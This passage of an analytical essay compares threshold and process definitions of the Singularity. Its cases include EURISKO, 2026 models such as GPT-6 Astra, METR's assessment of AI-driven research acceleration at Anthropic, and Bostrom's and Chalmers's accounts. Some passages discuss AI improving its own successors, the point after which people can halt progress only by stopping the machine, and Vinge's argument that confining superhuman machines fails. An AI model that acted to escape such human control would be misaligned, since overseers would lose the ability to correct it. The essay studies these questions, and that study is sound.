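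The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea at Hanson's invitation, gave a practical reason to expect less from speed. A very fast human-level mind would still need the cooperation of slower minds and would have to wait for the results of experiments. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a human, waiting one minute for a colleague's answer would take almost seventeen hours of her own time, and a month-long experiment would take 83 years.

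The effect on her output depends on how much of the work is waiting. The table shows a project that takes an ordinary researcher ten years, assuming the upload speeds up the thinking a thousandfold but does not shorten the waiting.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Time the upload needs | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 days | 1,000 |
| 1 per cent | 40 days | 91 |
| 10 per cent | 1 year and 3 days | 9.9 |
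| 50 per cent | 5 years and 2 days | 2.0 |

A researcher with a sped-up mind would transform pure mathematics, but in a field where experiments take half the time, she would only be about as productive as two people.

More also argued that a community of humans can match a fast mind by dividing up the work. A thousand researchers supply as many hours of thought in a year as the upload does. But they can't divide a proof in which each step depends on the one before, and they spend much of their time explaining things to one another. He expected a few fast minds to change little. He thought millions of them working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but still no radical break.

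The upload does not meet the process definition if she spends her thousand years on mathematics, because the engineers gave her the speed and she doesn't use it to improve any mind. If she designs a faster computer, moves onto it and designs another, her speed contributes to the next gain. But the process definition requires gains in intelligence, so we again have to decide whether speed counts as intelligence. More doubted that such minds would soon find a way to become more intelligent, because human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not raised it. The two definitions don't really conflict over the upload, since applying either one requires the same decision about speed.

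### An explosion that nobody observes

Hutter extends the case to a whole society of uploads who live in a virtual world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the computers speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change. Those who can look out at the real world see it slow down, and its people seem slower "but not dumber".

People outside can at first record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further behind as they watch. At the researcher's rate, one hour of recording takes six weeks to watch. Later their equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical properties. The inhabitants also have reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter suspects that outsiders would eventually see only an odd physical process, with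 nothing to connect it to intelligence.

He then asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. He thinks the answer depends on what intelligence is, and he favours a definition he developed with Shane Legg, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If a mind and its environment speed up together, the mind acts exactly as before and achieves the same goals, so a uniform speed-up alone is not an intelligence explosion by this definition.

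A real gain in intelligence could also go unobserved. The inhabitants might redesign their own minds as well and become more intelligent than any human, too fast for any outsider to follow. Neither definition mentions an observer, so both would count this as a Singularity. But the threshold definition would lose some of its appeal, because nobody outside could tell when the threshold was crossed.

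### Firms and markets

Hutter allows that such a society might undergo an intelligence explosion as a single "super-organism" even if none of its members became more intelligent. Damien Sullivan thought human society had already done something similar. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer builds an airliner that none of its employees fully understands. Every few years the company's managers reorganise the design office, and the reorganised office works out what to change next.

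Sullivan's own examples were the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel, which he had heard no one person could fully understand. He conceded that the consciousness involved is only human, but argued that a chief executive's decisions rest on far more prior work than one brain could do and have consequences more complex than one person could produce. He described the market as an ocean of minds in which large structures form and dissolve. In the 1940s, much of it organised to produce weapons and soldiers. Later, part of it combined to put people on the Moon, then broke up when the effort proved unsustainable.

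Sullivan also borrowed from Vinge's fiction, in which civilisations in the upper regions of the galaxy make goods that those lower down can't copy, even when they understand them. He said the same of rich countries. Their people are much like people elsewhere, but widespread literacy and reliable contracts let them organise better. If he is right, groups can achieve superhuman results without any superhuman members.

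The aircraft manufacturer meets the bare process definition, since each reorganisation helps produce the next. It also meets the threshold definition if a firm can count as an intelligence and building airliners is a fair test. Supporters of either definition can answer that only a single mind counts. Vinge took roughly this view in a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies to the thirteen, where he called the idea of corporations as living creatures "a whimsy or a legal contrivance", at least for the present.

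Vinge cannot easily insist on a single mind, though. One of his four routes to the Singularity was a computer network and its users together becoming a superhuman intelligence, and he had urged engineers to regard a team working over a local network as "a combination organism". His later picture of a superhuman mind with an ordinary conscious part also fits Sullivan's chief executive and her firm. The parts of a brain exchange information much faster than the departments of a company do, but this is a difference of degree. Sullivan thought linking people's brains directly would make them more efficient without changing the type of process.

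Hutter gives a better reason to doubt that firms surpass individuals. He writes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more people take part. A board of twelve may well decide worse than its best member would alone. So although the manufacturer surpasses every individual at building airliners, it does not surpass the ablest person at every activity, and it fails Good's standard even if a firm counts as a mind.

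A second way to defend the threshold definition is to take humanity working together as the human level. No firm can exceed that level, because its employees are part of humanity. The world market can't exceed it either, because the market is humanity working together. This answers Sullivan's argument, but only if we compare the market with the humanity of its own day. If we fix the standard at a past date, as we did to deal with Lorrey's objection that the human standard keeps moving, then the market of 2026 easily surpasses the humanity of 1926, and every century of ordinary progress would contain a Singularity.

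Supporters of the process definition can't use this reply, because their definition doesn't refer to human-level intelligence. They can require a minimum pace instead, and Sullivan's later message supports this. He saw no reason why the loop in which engineers use each chip to design a better one should be explosive rather than exponential.

The requirement has to be a minimum speed of growth rather than a sudden increase in it. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Requiring the economy to double within a year excludes all three periods, whereas requiring growth to become at least fifty times faster would include both farming, which made it nearly 280 times faster, and industry, which made it sixty times faster.

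Economic growth may also be the wrong thing to measure. Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into a shared soup of thinking abilities while "an economist was observing nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". That would change human life more than the industrial revolution did, but a definition of the singularity that requires a minimum rate of economic growth would exclude it.

### A machine that only people improve

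Suppose engineers build a single machine that is better than any person at every intellectual activity. Its owners use it to diagnose patients and draft treaties. Human engineers design each new version without the machine's help and make it a little better every year.

The first version of the machine is the Singularity under the threshold definition, but no version is under the process definition, however good the machine becomes, because its intelligence is not used to improve it.

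A machine more intelligent than any human might not improve itself. Good argued that such a machine must be able to design better machines than we can, but its owners may decide not to use that ability. They might be afraid of what the machine would design, or the law might forbid it.

Deep Blue became perhaps the best chess player on earth without improving itself. IBM's engineers built and improved it, and, as Hutter notes, it could do nothing but play chess. Good's argument applies only to machines with general ability, so it doesn't cover Deep Blue, whose skill at chess didn't include skill at designing computers. By that argument, a machine that surpasses us in general could begin to improve itself whenever its owners allowed it.

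Vinge thought that such restraint would not last. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge answered that every advance in automation gives its owner such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought that rules strict enough to control a machine would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. These are reasons to expect that owners will soon let their machines do the design work, but they don't affect whether the years before that count as a Singularity.

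The engineers would also struggle to keep the machine out of their work. If they let it check a calculation or write a few lines of code for the next version, as AI laboratories already do, its intelligence contributes to the next gain. Even a medical discovery by the machine that kept the chief engineer alive would contribute something. If any contribution counted, almost every case would be self-improvement, so a useful test has to measure how much of the gain depends on the machine.

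Two laboratories could each have a machine that improves by 10 per cent a year, with people doing all the research in the first and the machine doing it all in the second. After ten years, both machines would be 2.6 times as capable as they were at the start. If all the researchers then resigned, the first machine would stay at 2.6 times its original capability, while the second would reach 6.7 times after another ten years. The process definition distinguishes the two laboratories from the beginning, even while the threshold definition treats them alike.

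The threshold definition is the better guide to some of the social effects. Vinge expected automation to replace people in increasingly high-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived. A machine that surpassed every lawyer and doctor, and was cheap to run, could bring that about without improving itself. The process definition is more useful for judging whether people could still stop the machine's progress by no longer working on it.

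### EURISKO

The opposite case is a program that improves its own methods while remaining far below human level. One example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976. LessWrong describes it as "one of the first recursively self-improving systems".

Lenat had earlier written AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical ideas by making small changes to pieces of code. It followed heuristics, or rules of thumb, he had supplied. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed AM's eventual failure on its inability to find new heuristics for the new areas of mathematics it reached. He therefore decided to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore.

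This was much harder than he had expected. Small changes to the code for a heuristic almost always produced a useless or harmful rule, although similar changes to the code for a mathematical function often produced another useful function. Lenat's solution was a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as the conditions for using it and the actions to take. Small changes to these parts usually produced rules that at least made sense.

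EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could examine, alter or create another. It scored the worth of each concept and kept a list of tasks in order of priority. After every task it analysed what had happened and how long it took. The program could detect and correct a new rule that ran too slowly, and Lenat reports that this happened many times with rules that other heuristics had created.

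EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat's team first added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how the program then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and adjusted the fleets after each battle. After dozens of simulations it had learned, for example, that enough armour makes a ship immune to energy guns, and it lowered the guns' score from 500 to 100.

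EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers' rule changes removed most of the fleet's unusual advantages, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons also used it to invent three-dimensional microelectronic devices, and three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules.

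EURISKO's improvement did not become a runaway process. In one run the program gradually ran out of things to try in the war game, and after some days it merged the remaining tasks into its general list for games. Lenat had also wanted EURISKO to rewrite its control code, the part that decides what to work on and how. He reports that this "has always resulted in bugs", because the program did not understand programming or learning well enough.

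EURISKO clearly fails the threshold definition. It beat people at designing imaginary fleets, with a good deal of help from Lenat, but it could not hold a conversation. It partly fits the process definition, like the researcher whose gains halve, because its heuristics improved heuristics but the improvement ran out. Lenat doesn't measure how much each round added, so we can't calculate a gain ratio.

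If repeated self-improvement is enough for a Singularity, EURISKO began one at Stanford around 1980, and it ended without any effect that people outside computer science needed to know about. That is absurd, and counting only improvements to the mind itself doesn't obviously help, because a program's heuristics are surely part of its mind. A defender of the definition could reply that heuristics are more like knowledge, and that the control code corresponds to the brain. EURISKO never managed to improve that code, so it would be like a student who keeps learning better ways to study but has the same brain. This reply is reasonable, but it makes whether a Singularity occurred depend on how a programmer happened to divide up the software.

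Nobody could have been certain beforehand that EURISKO would stall. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a Singularity when Lenat ran it. That figure seems high for a program that needed 146 handmade concepts to play one game, but a supporter of the process definition can't rule out a Singularity from such a program. Under the threshold definition, an observer in 1981 could at least have said that the Singularity had not yet happened.

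### Verdicts on the four cases

| Case | Threshold definition | Process definition | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload with an IQ of 130, running a thousand times faster than a brain | No by Good's standard; yes if output against a deadline is enough | No, unless she uses her speed to improve minds and speed counts as intelligence | Whether speed is a form of intelligence |
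| Firm that builds what no employee understands and reorganises itself | No if the standard is a single mind, the ablest person at every activity or humanity as a whole; yes if one superhuman product is enough | Yes, unless we require a single mind or a minimum pace | What counts as one mind, and how fast it must improve |
| Machine that surpasses every person but that only people improve | Yes, from the first version | No, as long as its work contributes nothing to the next version | Whether the Singularity is a level of ability or a way of improving |
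| EURISKO, which improved its own heuristics and then ran out of ideas | No | Yes if some rounds of self-improvement are enough; no if the gains must continue | How long self-improvement must last, and which parts of a program belong to its mind |

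## Whether the AI of 2026 meets either definition

The AI systems of 2026 are harder to classify than EURISKO or a machine that only people improve. They do some things better than most experts but fail at others that a competent engineer can do, so it is unclear whether they exceed human level. It is also unclear whether they improve themselves, because developers use them to build their successors but still do part of the work themselves.

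### What GPT-6 Astra can and cannot do

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, which quotes him, describes AGI as AI that can learn and reason like humans. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Under the first description, AGI only has to match humans, so it could arrive without meeting the threshold definition, which requires a mind that exceeds human level.

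Brockman was talking about a moment that people would recognise only afterwards. If he is right, the threshold definition loses part of its main advantage, because the crossing would be as hard to date at the time as the start of a process.

Astra's best results are in mathematics. Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Most people could not solve any of these problems, so the model is far better at mathematics than the average person.

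Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret because they depend on the harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. Live Science reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use, and 62.7 per cent with the neutral Standard harness.

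Which score describes Astra depends on whether the harness is part of the mind. The threshold definition requires only that technology has produced an intelligence above human level, and a model with its harness is also a product of technology, so the higher score can reasonably count. But a harness that suits one test may help little elsewhere, and the 37-point gap suggests that Astra's ability to learn new things depends heavily on its surroundings.

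The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not consider even a perfect score proof of AGI. Its organisers point out that the puzzles are closed and deterministic, meaning the same action always has the same effect, while the real world is open-ended. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, still called Astra the best model it had tested.

An update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a test closer to ordinary work. It estimates how often the company's coding agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed at research tasks of different lengths. Their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them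 and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

### Why the verdict depends on the list of abilities

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass the ablest person in every intellectual activity, so one clear weakness is enough to fail that standard. Present AI fails it because agents fail three times out of four at a common programming job. Present AI also falls short of humanity working together. OpenAI writes that humans "remain a core part of the AI research loop", which would be surprising if its systems could outperform all of them.

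A more lenient standard, such as The Indian Express's "most tasks", lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but the result depends on how the tasks are listed. Suppose a list has ten kinds of work and AI surpasses the best humans at only four, including mathematics, so it fails. If the entry for mathematics is replaced with six entries for its branches, and AI surpasses the best humans in all six, it leads in nine of fifteen entries and passes, although the AI hasn't changed.

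If human level means the level of the average person, there is a strong case that AI has exceeded it in written, well-defined work. Few people could match Astra in mathematics, programming and law together. But the average, as we saw, is too low a standard for the Singularity.

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists several claims from one week in November. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart.

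If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, it achieves something no mathematician had managed alone. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the claimed proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such a check could show that the steps are valid, but not how much of the proof came from Claude and how much from the mathematician. Vinge raised the same problem in 1993 with his remark about a PhD with a good workstation. Technology may have produced a mathematician better than any before if we count the pair as one mind, but to judge the machine by itself, we need to know what it would have done alone.

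Better tests might not settle the question, because AI systems are changing faster than the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. IQ scores have a similar weakness, since they are unreliable for the people the threshold definition needs to rank.

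### How much of Anthropic's progress comes from AI

The best evidence about the process definition comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

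METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though METR considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

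AI's 80 per cent share of the acceleration amounts to about 38 per cent of present progress. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. AI's share of that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is about 38 per cent of 1.9. Without AI's help the pace would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18, and a year's progress at the present pace would take about nineteen months.

Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The table shows the same calculation for these figures, assuming that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration in each case.

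| Present pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's help | Share of progress due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 7% |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 23% |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 38% |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 52% |

Even the highest estimate puts AI's share of the credit at about half. The true share may be somewhat higher, because researchers already used AI in the earlier period and the old pace includes that help. It may also be lower. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

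*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. But writing code is only one part of research, and someone has to decide what the code should do.

Anthropic also publishes an index that rates research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement, through tasks that AI leads, to full automation. According to *AI Just Reached A Tipping Point* (ProtectOurFreedom, 2026), a forum post summarising a video, Claude leads about 26 per cent of the work of developing new models, up from under 1 per cent in February. These tasks fall short of full automation, so people still supervise them. When Anthropic published the figure in September, it noted that its own models had made the ratings. These models may overrate the work of other versions of Claude, and a count of tasks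 doesn't show which tasks mattered. The rise is more informative than the 26 per cent figure itself, if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

Employees gave by far the highest estimates. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. The gap between twelve and two could arise if AI sped up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, because the whole would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The upload who thought a thousand times faster but had to wait for experiments was limited in the same way.

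### Whether the improvement would continue without people

The first condition of the process definition is that a round of work produces a more intelligent successor. Anthropic's models meet it, at least on the tasks that the benchmarks cover. They also pass our simple test for the second condition, since METR's figures imply that the next improvement would have come later without the last one.

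But helping with a round of research is different from carrying it out. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. According to METR's report, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. The researchers also described signs that this could change soon.

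The growth equation can show the difference. Write I for the AI's level of intelligence, t for time and h for the amount of human research effort. If AI only makes people more productive, progress follows

dI/dt = h · s(I)

where s(I) is the factor by which AI multiplies human effort. If AI can also do research alone, a second term appears:

dI/dt = h · s(I) + a(I)

If all the researchers resigned, h would be zero. Progress would then stop in the first equation, however large s had become, but continue at the rate a(I) in the second. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is close to the first equation, with a small a(I) that may soon grow. If the researchers instead lost their AI, the pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.18. People are therefore still essential to the process, even though AI is very useful.

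The first equation can still produce explosive growth. If h stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially when s rises in proportion to I, and goes to infinity in finite time when s rises with the square of I. A process can therefore accelerate enormously while people take part in every round, as long as their time doesn't become the limit, so human involvement is little reassurance to someone who fears the speed of change.

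Whether the acceleration will continue is uncertain. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October 2026. They are a small sample from a few months, and their makers had not yet released them for outsiders to test.

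A single jump in the pace of progress and a continuing acceleration look the same at first. Suppose progress used to add 1 point a year and now adds 2. If the pace has jumped once, the next three years add 2 points each, or 6 in all. If it doubles every year, they add 2, 4 and 8, or 14 in all. Either way, the total after the first year is 2. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but was not confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

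Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Our researcher improves herself when she takes her own drug, but a version of Claude only helps to build its successor, which then replaces it. The process definition allows for successors. However, Anthropic, including its staff, carries out the whole round, much as the aircraft manufacturer reorganises its own design office. It differs from the manufacturer because training produces a more capable network, while reorganising an office leaves the brains in it unchanged. The restriction to improvements in the mind itself, which excluded schooling and science, therefore does not exclude present AI.

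### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up. ProtectOurFreedom describes it as the point at which AI roughly doubles the pace of the company's research, largely through automation. A doubling has a natural meaning, since AI then contributes as much to progress as everything else together. If AI multiplies the pace by a factor s, a share 1 − 1/s of the progress would not have happened in the same time without it, and at a factor of 2 that share is half.

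Anthropic's statements on whether it had reached this point changed within a few months. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

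The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models Anthropic had not released. ProtectOurFreedom reports that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that, by its internal estimates, it had met the threshold or expected to.

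In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. We calculate a smaller effect from the public figures. If the pace is 1.9 with AI and 1.18 without it, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6. This is compatible with METR's view, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is much larger than the difference between 1.6 and 2.

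Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

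Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. A company preparing such a sale might want investors to believe that its research is accelerating. However, METR criticised Anthropic's public report for understating the acceleration, and KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. I think the missing evidence is a better reason for caution than anyone's motives.

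### How much human work the definition allows

People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because their definitions allow different amounts of human work. OpenAI defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly called it "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" in an essay of 12 September quoted by KSL. The Indian Express uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention.

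| Definition | Human work allowed | Does the AI of 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI accelerates the development of future AI | Any amount | Yes |
| Amodei: AI's ability to build the next generation is growing | Any amount, as long as AI's ability grows | Yes |
| The Indian Express: AI develops its successor fully autonomously | None | No |

OpenAI's definition is useful for a company that wants governments to require regular reports, because it covers the early stages. It is too weak to define the Singularity, because it would also cover Sullivan's chip designers if their programs counted as AI. OpenAI seems to recognise a further stage, since it tells readers not to take its reporting as an intention to pursue "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

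The definition that allows no human work is too strict, because a single technician replacing broken disks would rule a case out.

A better test would consider what people contribute as well as how much. Several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. But no disclosed system, they write, "sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors". These are the difficult parts of the work, and the technician does neither.

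Designing successors seems the more important of the two. If people told a machine to make its successor better at medicine, and the machine worked out how to do it without help, most of us would say that AI was improving AI, because the machine's intelligence produced the gain even though people chose the goal. The AI of 2026 does not yet meet the process definition by this test, although it contributes a good deal to a process that people still direct. This could change quickly, because a laboratory might hand the design work to AI within a few months and without announcing it.

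OpenAI's rating of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is another source of confusion. In November the company rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it was the first externally released model to reach that level. The rating describes what the model can do, so it would stay the same even if nobody ever used the model for AI research. It therefore marks a threshold, but for one particular ability rather than for intelligence in general.

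### What people say has begun

Google's leaders have described a process that includes people. The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that the company's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with its researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said AI was already improving the speed at which Google trains and releases models. Both statements fit OpenAI's weak definition, though neither implies that the models could continue without people.

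Forecasters often have the stricter sense in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of predictions made after METR's report, thezvi warns that people are forecasting different things. He puts the chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. Someone who holds that recursive self-improvement has already begun could accept that estimate.

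The word "Singularity" is still ambiguous in these debates. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay by the sceptic Naam (2026), describes a widespread belief that AI will become better at improving itself until its abilities "take off" and create a technological Singularity. This puts self-improvement before the Singularity, whereas the Singularity Institute used the word for the first smarter-than-human mind and expected snowballing self-improvement to follow. By the order in Naam's introduction, self-improvement could be well under way in 2026 without the Singularity having started.

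Bauschard claims that we are already entering the Singularity. He describes the usual picture as one in which machines outthink us, start to improve themselves and set off an explosion. Besides the mathematical proofs, he cites a physicist who developed a proposal about quantum gravity over months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian who, with the model's help, took 22 minutes to work out who had probably drawn an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. If experts confirm them, these examples of what people can do with AI will support the claim that machines are beginning to outthink us in some fields. They are not evidence that AI is improving itself, because a machine that only people improve could have produced them all.

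## Definitions that combine a threshold with a process, and how to choose

Bauschard's mathematical proofs are evidence of what AI can do, while METR's figures concern how much AI contributes to building its successors. Both kinds of evidence could help determine whether the Singularity has come, and several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions that use both.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term from the literature. Two of them, "intelligence explosion" and "emergence of superintelligence", are close to the process and threshold definitions. Another places the Singularity at the point where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of what most people mean. Sandberg observes that writers often conflate things that will probably happen at the same time but need not.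 A combined definition avoids this confusion only if it states which of its parts a case must have to qualify.

### Bostrom's crossover

In *Past developments and present capabilities*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" because it has been applied to many different ideas. Later in the book, he marks several points in a takeoff, which begins when a machine matches the ability of a typical adult with modern tools. He fixes that standard at its 2014 level so that later gains in human ability don't change it. During the takeoff, the machine may pass a point he calls the crossover, after which its improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than people's work on it.

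The crossover is therefore a threshold, but it concerns who does the improving and not how intelligent the machine is. Bostrom's account of growth shows how it works. He divides the skilled effort that goes into improving a system by the system's resistance to improvement, and the result is the speed at which its intelligence rises. In a simple version,

dI/dt = (c + I)/k

Here *I* is the machine's intelligence, which also measures the effort it puts into improving itself. The constant *c* is the effort of everyone else, and *k* is the resistance. The machine passes the crossover when *I* exceeds *c*.

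Suppose a machine starts at 1, outsiders contribute 10 and k is ten years. The machine reaches the crossover after about six years, at a level of 10. If the outsiders double their effort to 20, the machine is better after six years, at 18, but the extra effort delays the crossover by more than five months. A laboratory could also bring the crossover forward by cutting staff. If a machine at level 5 has outside help worth 10, and its owners cut that help to 4, the machine passes the crossover immediately, but its growth slows by 40 per cent.

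The equation also assumes that the contributions of people and machines can be added together. In the AI research of 2026 they mostly multiply, because AI makes researchers more productive but can do little without them. On our earlier estimate, Anthropic would lose about 38 per cent of its pace without AI and nearly all of it without people. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so "mainly" has no clear meaning here. Even so, it would be odd to say that such a system had already crossed over.

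The researcher whose gains halve passes the crossover with her first treatment, since she finds it and takes it herself. The crossover depends on her share of the work, not on how long her gains last. If we also credit the thousands of pharmacologists whose results she uses, she may never pass it. The violinist engineered to an IQ of 200 doesn't pass it, because geneticists did all the work.

Bostrom can avoid calling the researcher's fading gains a Singularity because he treats the crossover as only a landmark within a takeoff, and a takeoff ends in superintelligence. A definition based on the crossover alone would need an added requirement for how far the improvement goes. The crossover is more useful for questions of control, because after it people can no longer stop most of the progress by stopping their own work and have to stop the machine.

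### Chalmers's stages

Chalmers uses levels of intelligence as stages in an argument. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises, each of which holds only if no defeater intervenes:

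1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" and "before too long" to mean within centuries, and "soon after" to mean within decades or years.

For the step to AI, Chalmers argues that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers could in principle emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to too. The step to AI+ rests on his claim that programmers can extend the methods that produce AI. For the step to AI++, he uses Good's argument and states its missing assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth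 is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. At one generation a year, that takes about half a century, which fits "within decades".

Only the step to AI++ involves sustained self-improvement. Human programmers could build AI+ by themselves, and under the threshold definition the Singularity would then have happened, even if no further improvement followed.

Chalmers prefers to use the name for what follows the moment intelligence first exceeds human level. In his 2012 reply to critics, he defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, or intelligence far above human level, "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn".

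If we apply the stages to people as well as machines, the researcher whose gains halve stays between the average and the most able person. The violinist reaches the AI+ level when she overtakes the most able adult, and stays there. Neither case counts as a singularity under the 2012 definition, which also excludes schooling, EURISKO and the clinic that improves its patients a little every year. The definition therefore avoids nearly all the absurd results of the simpler ones.

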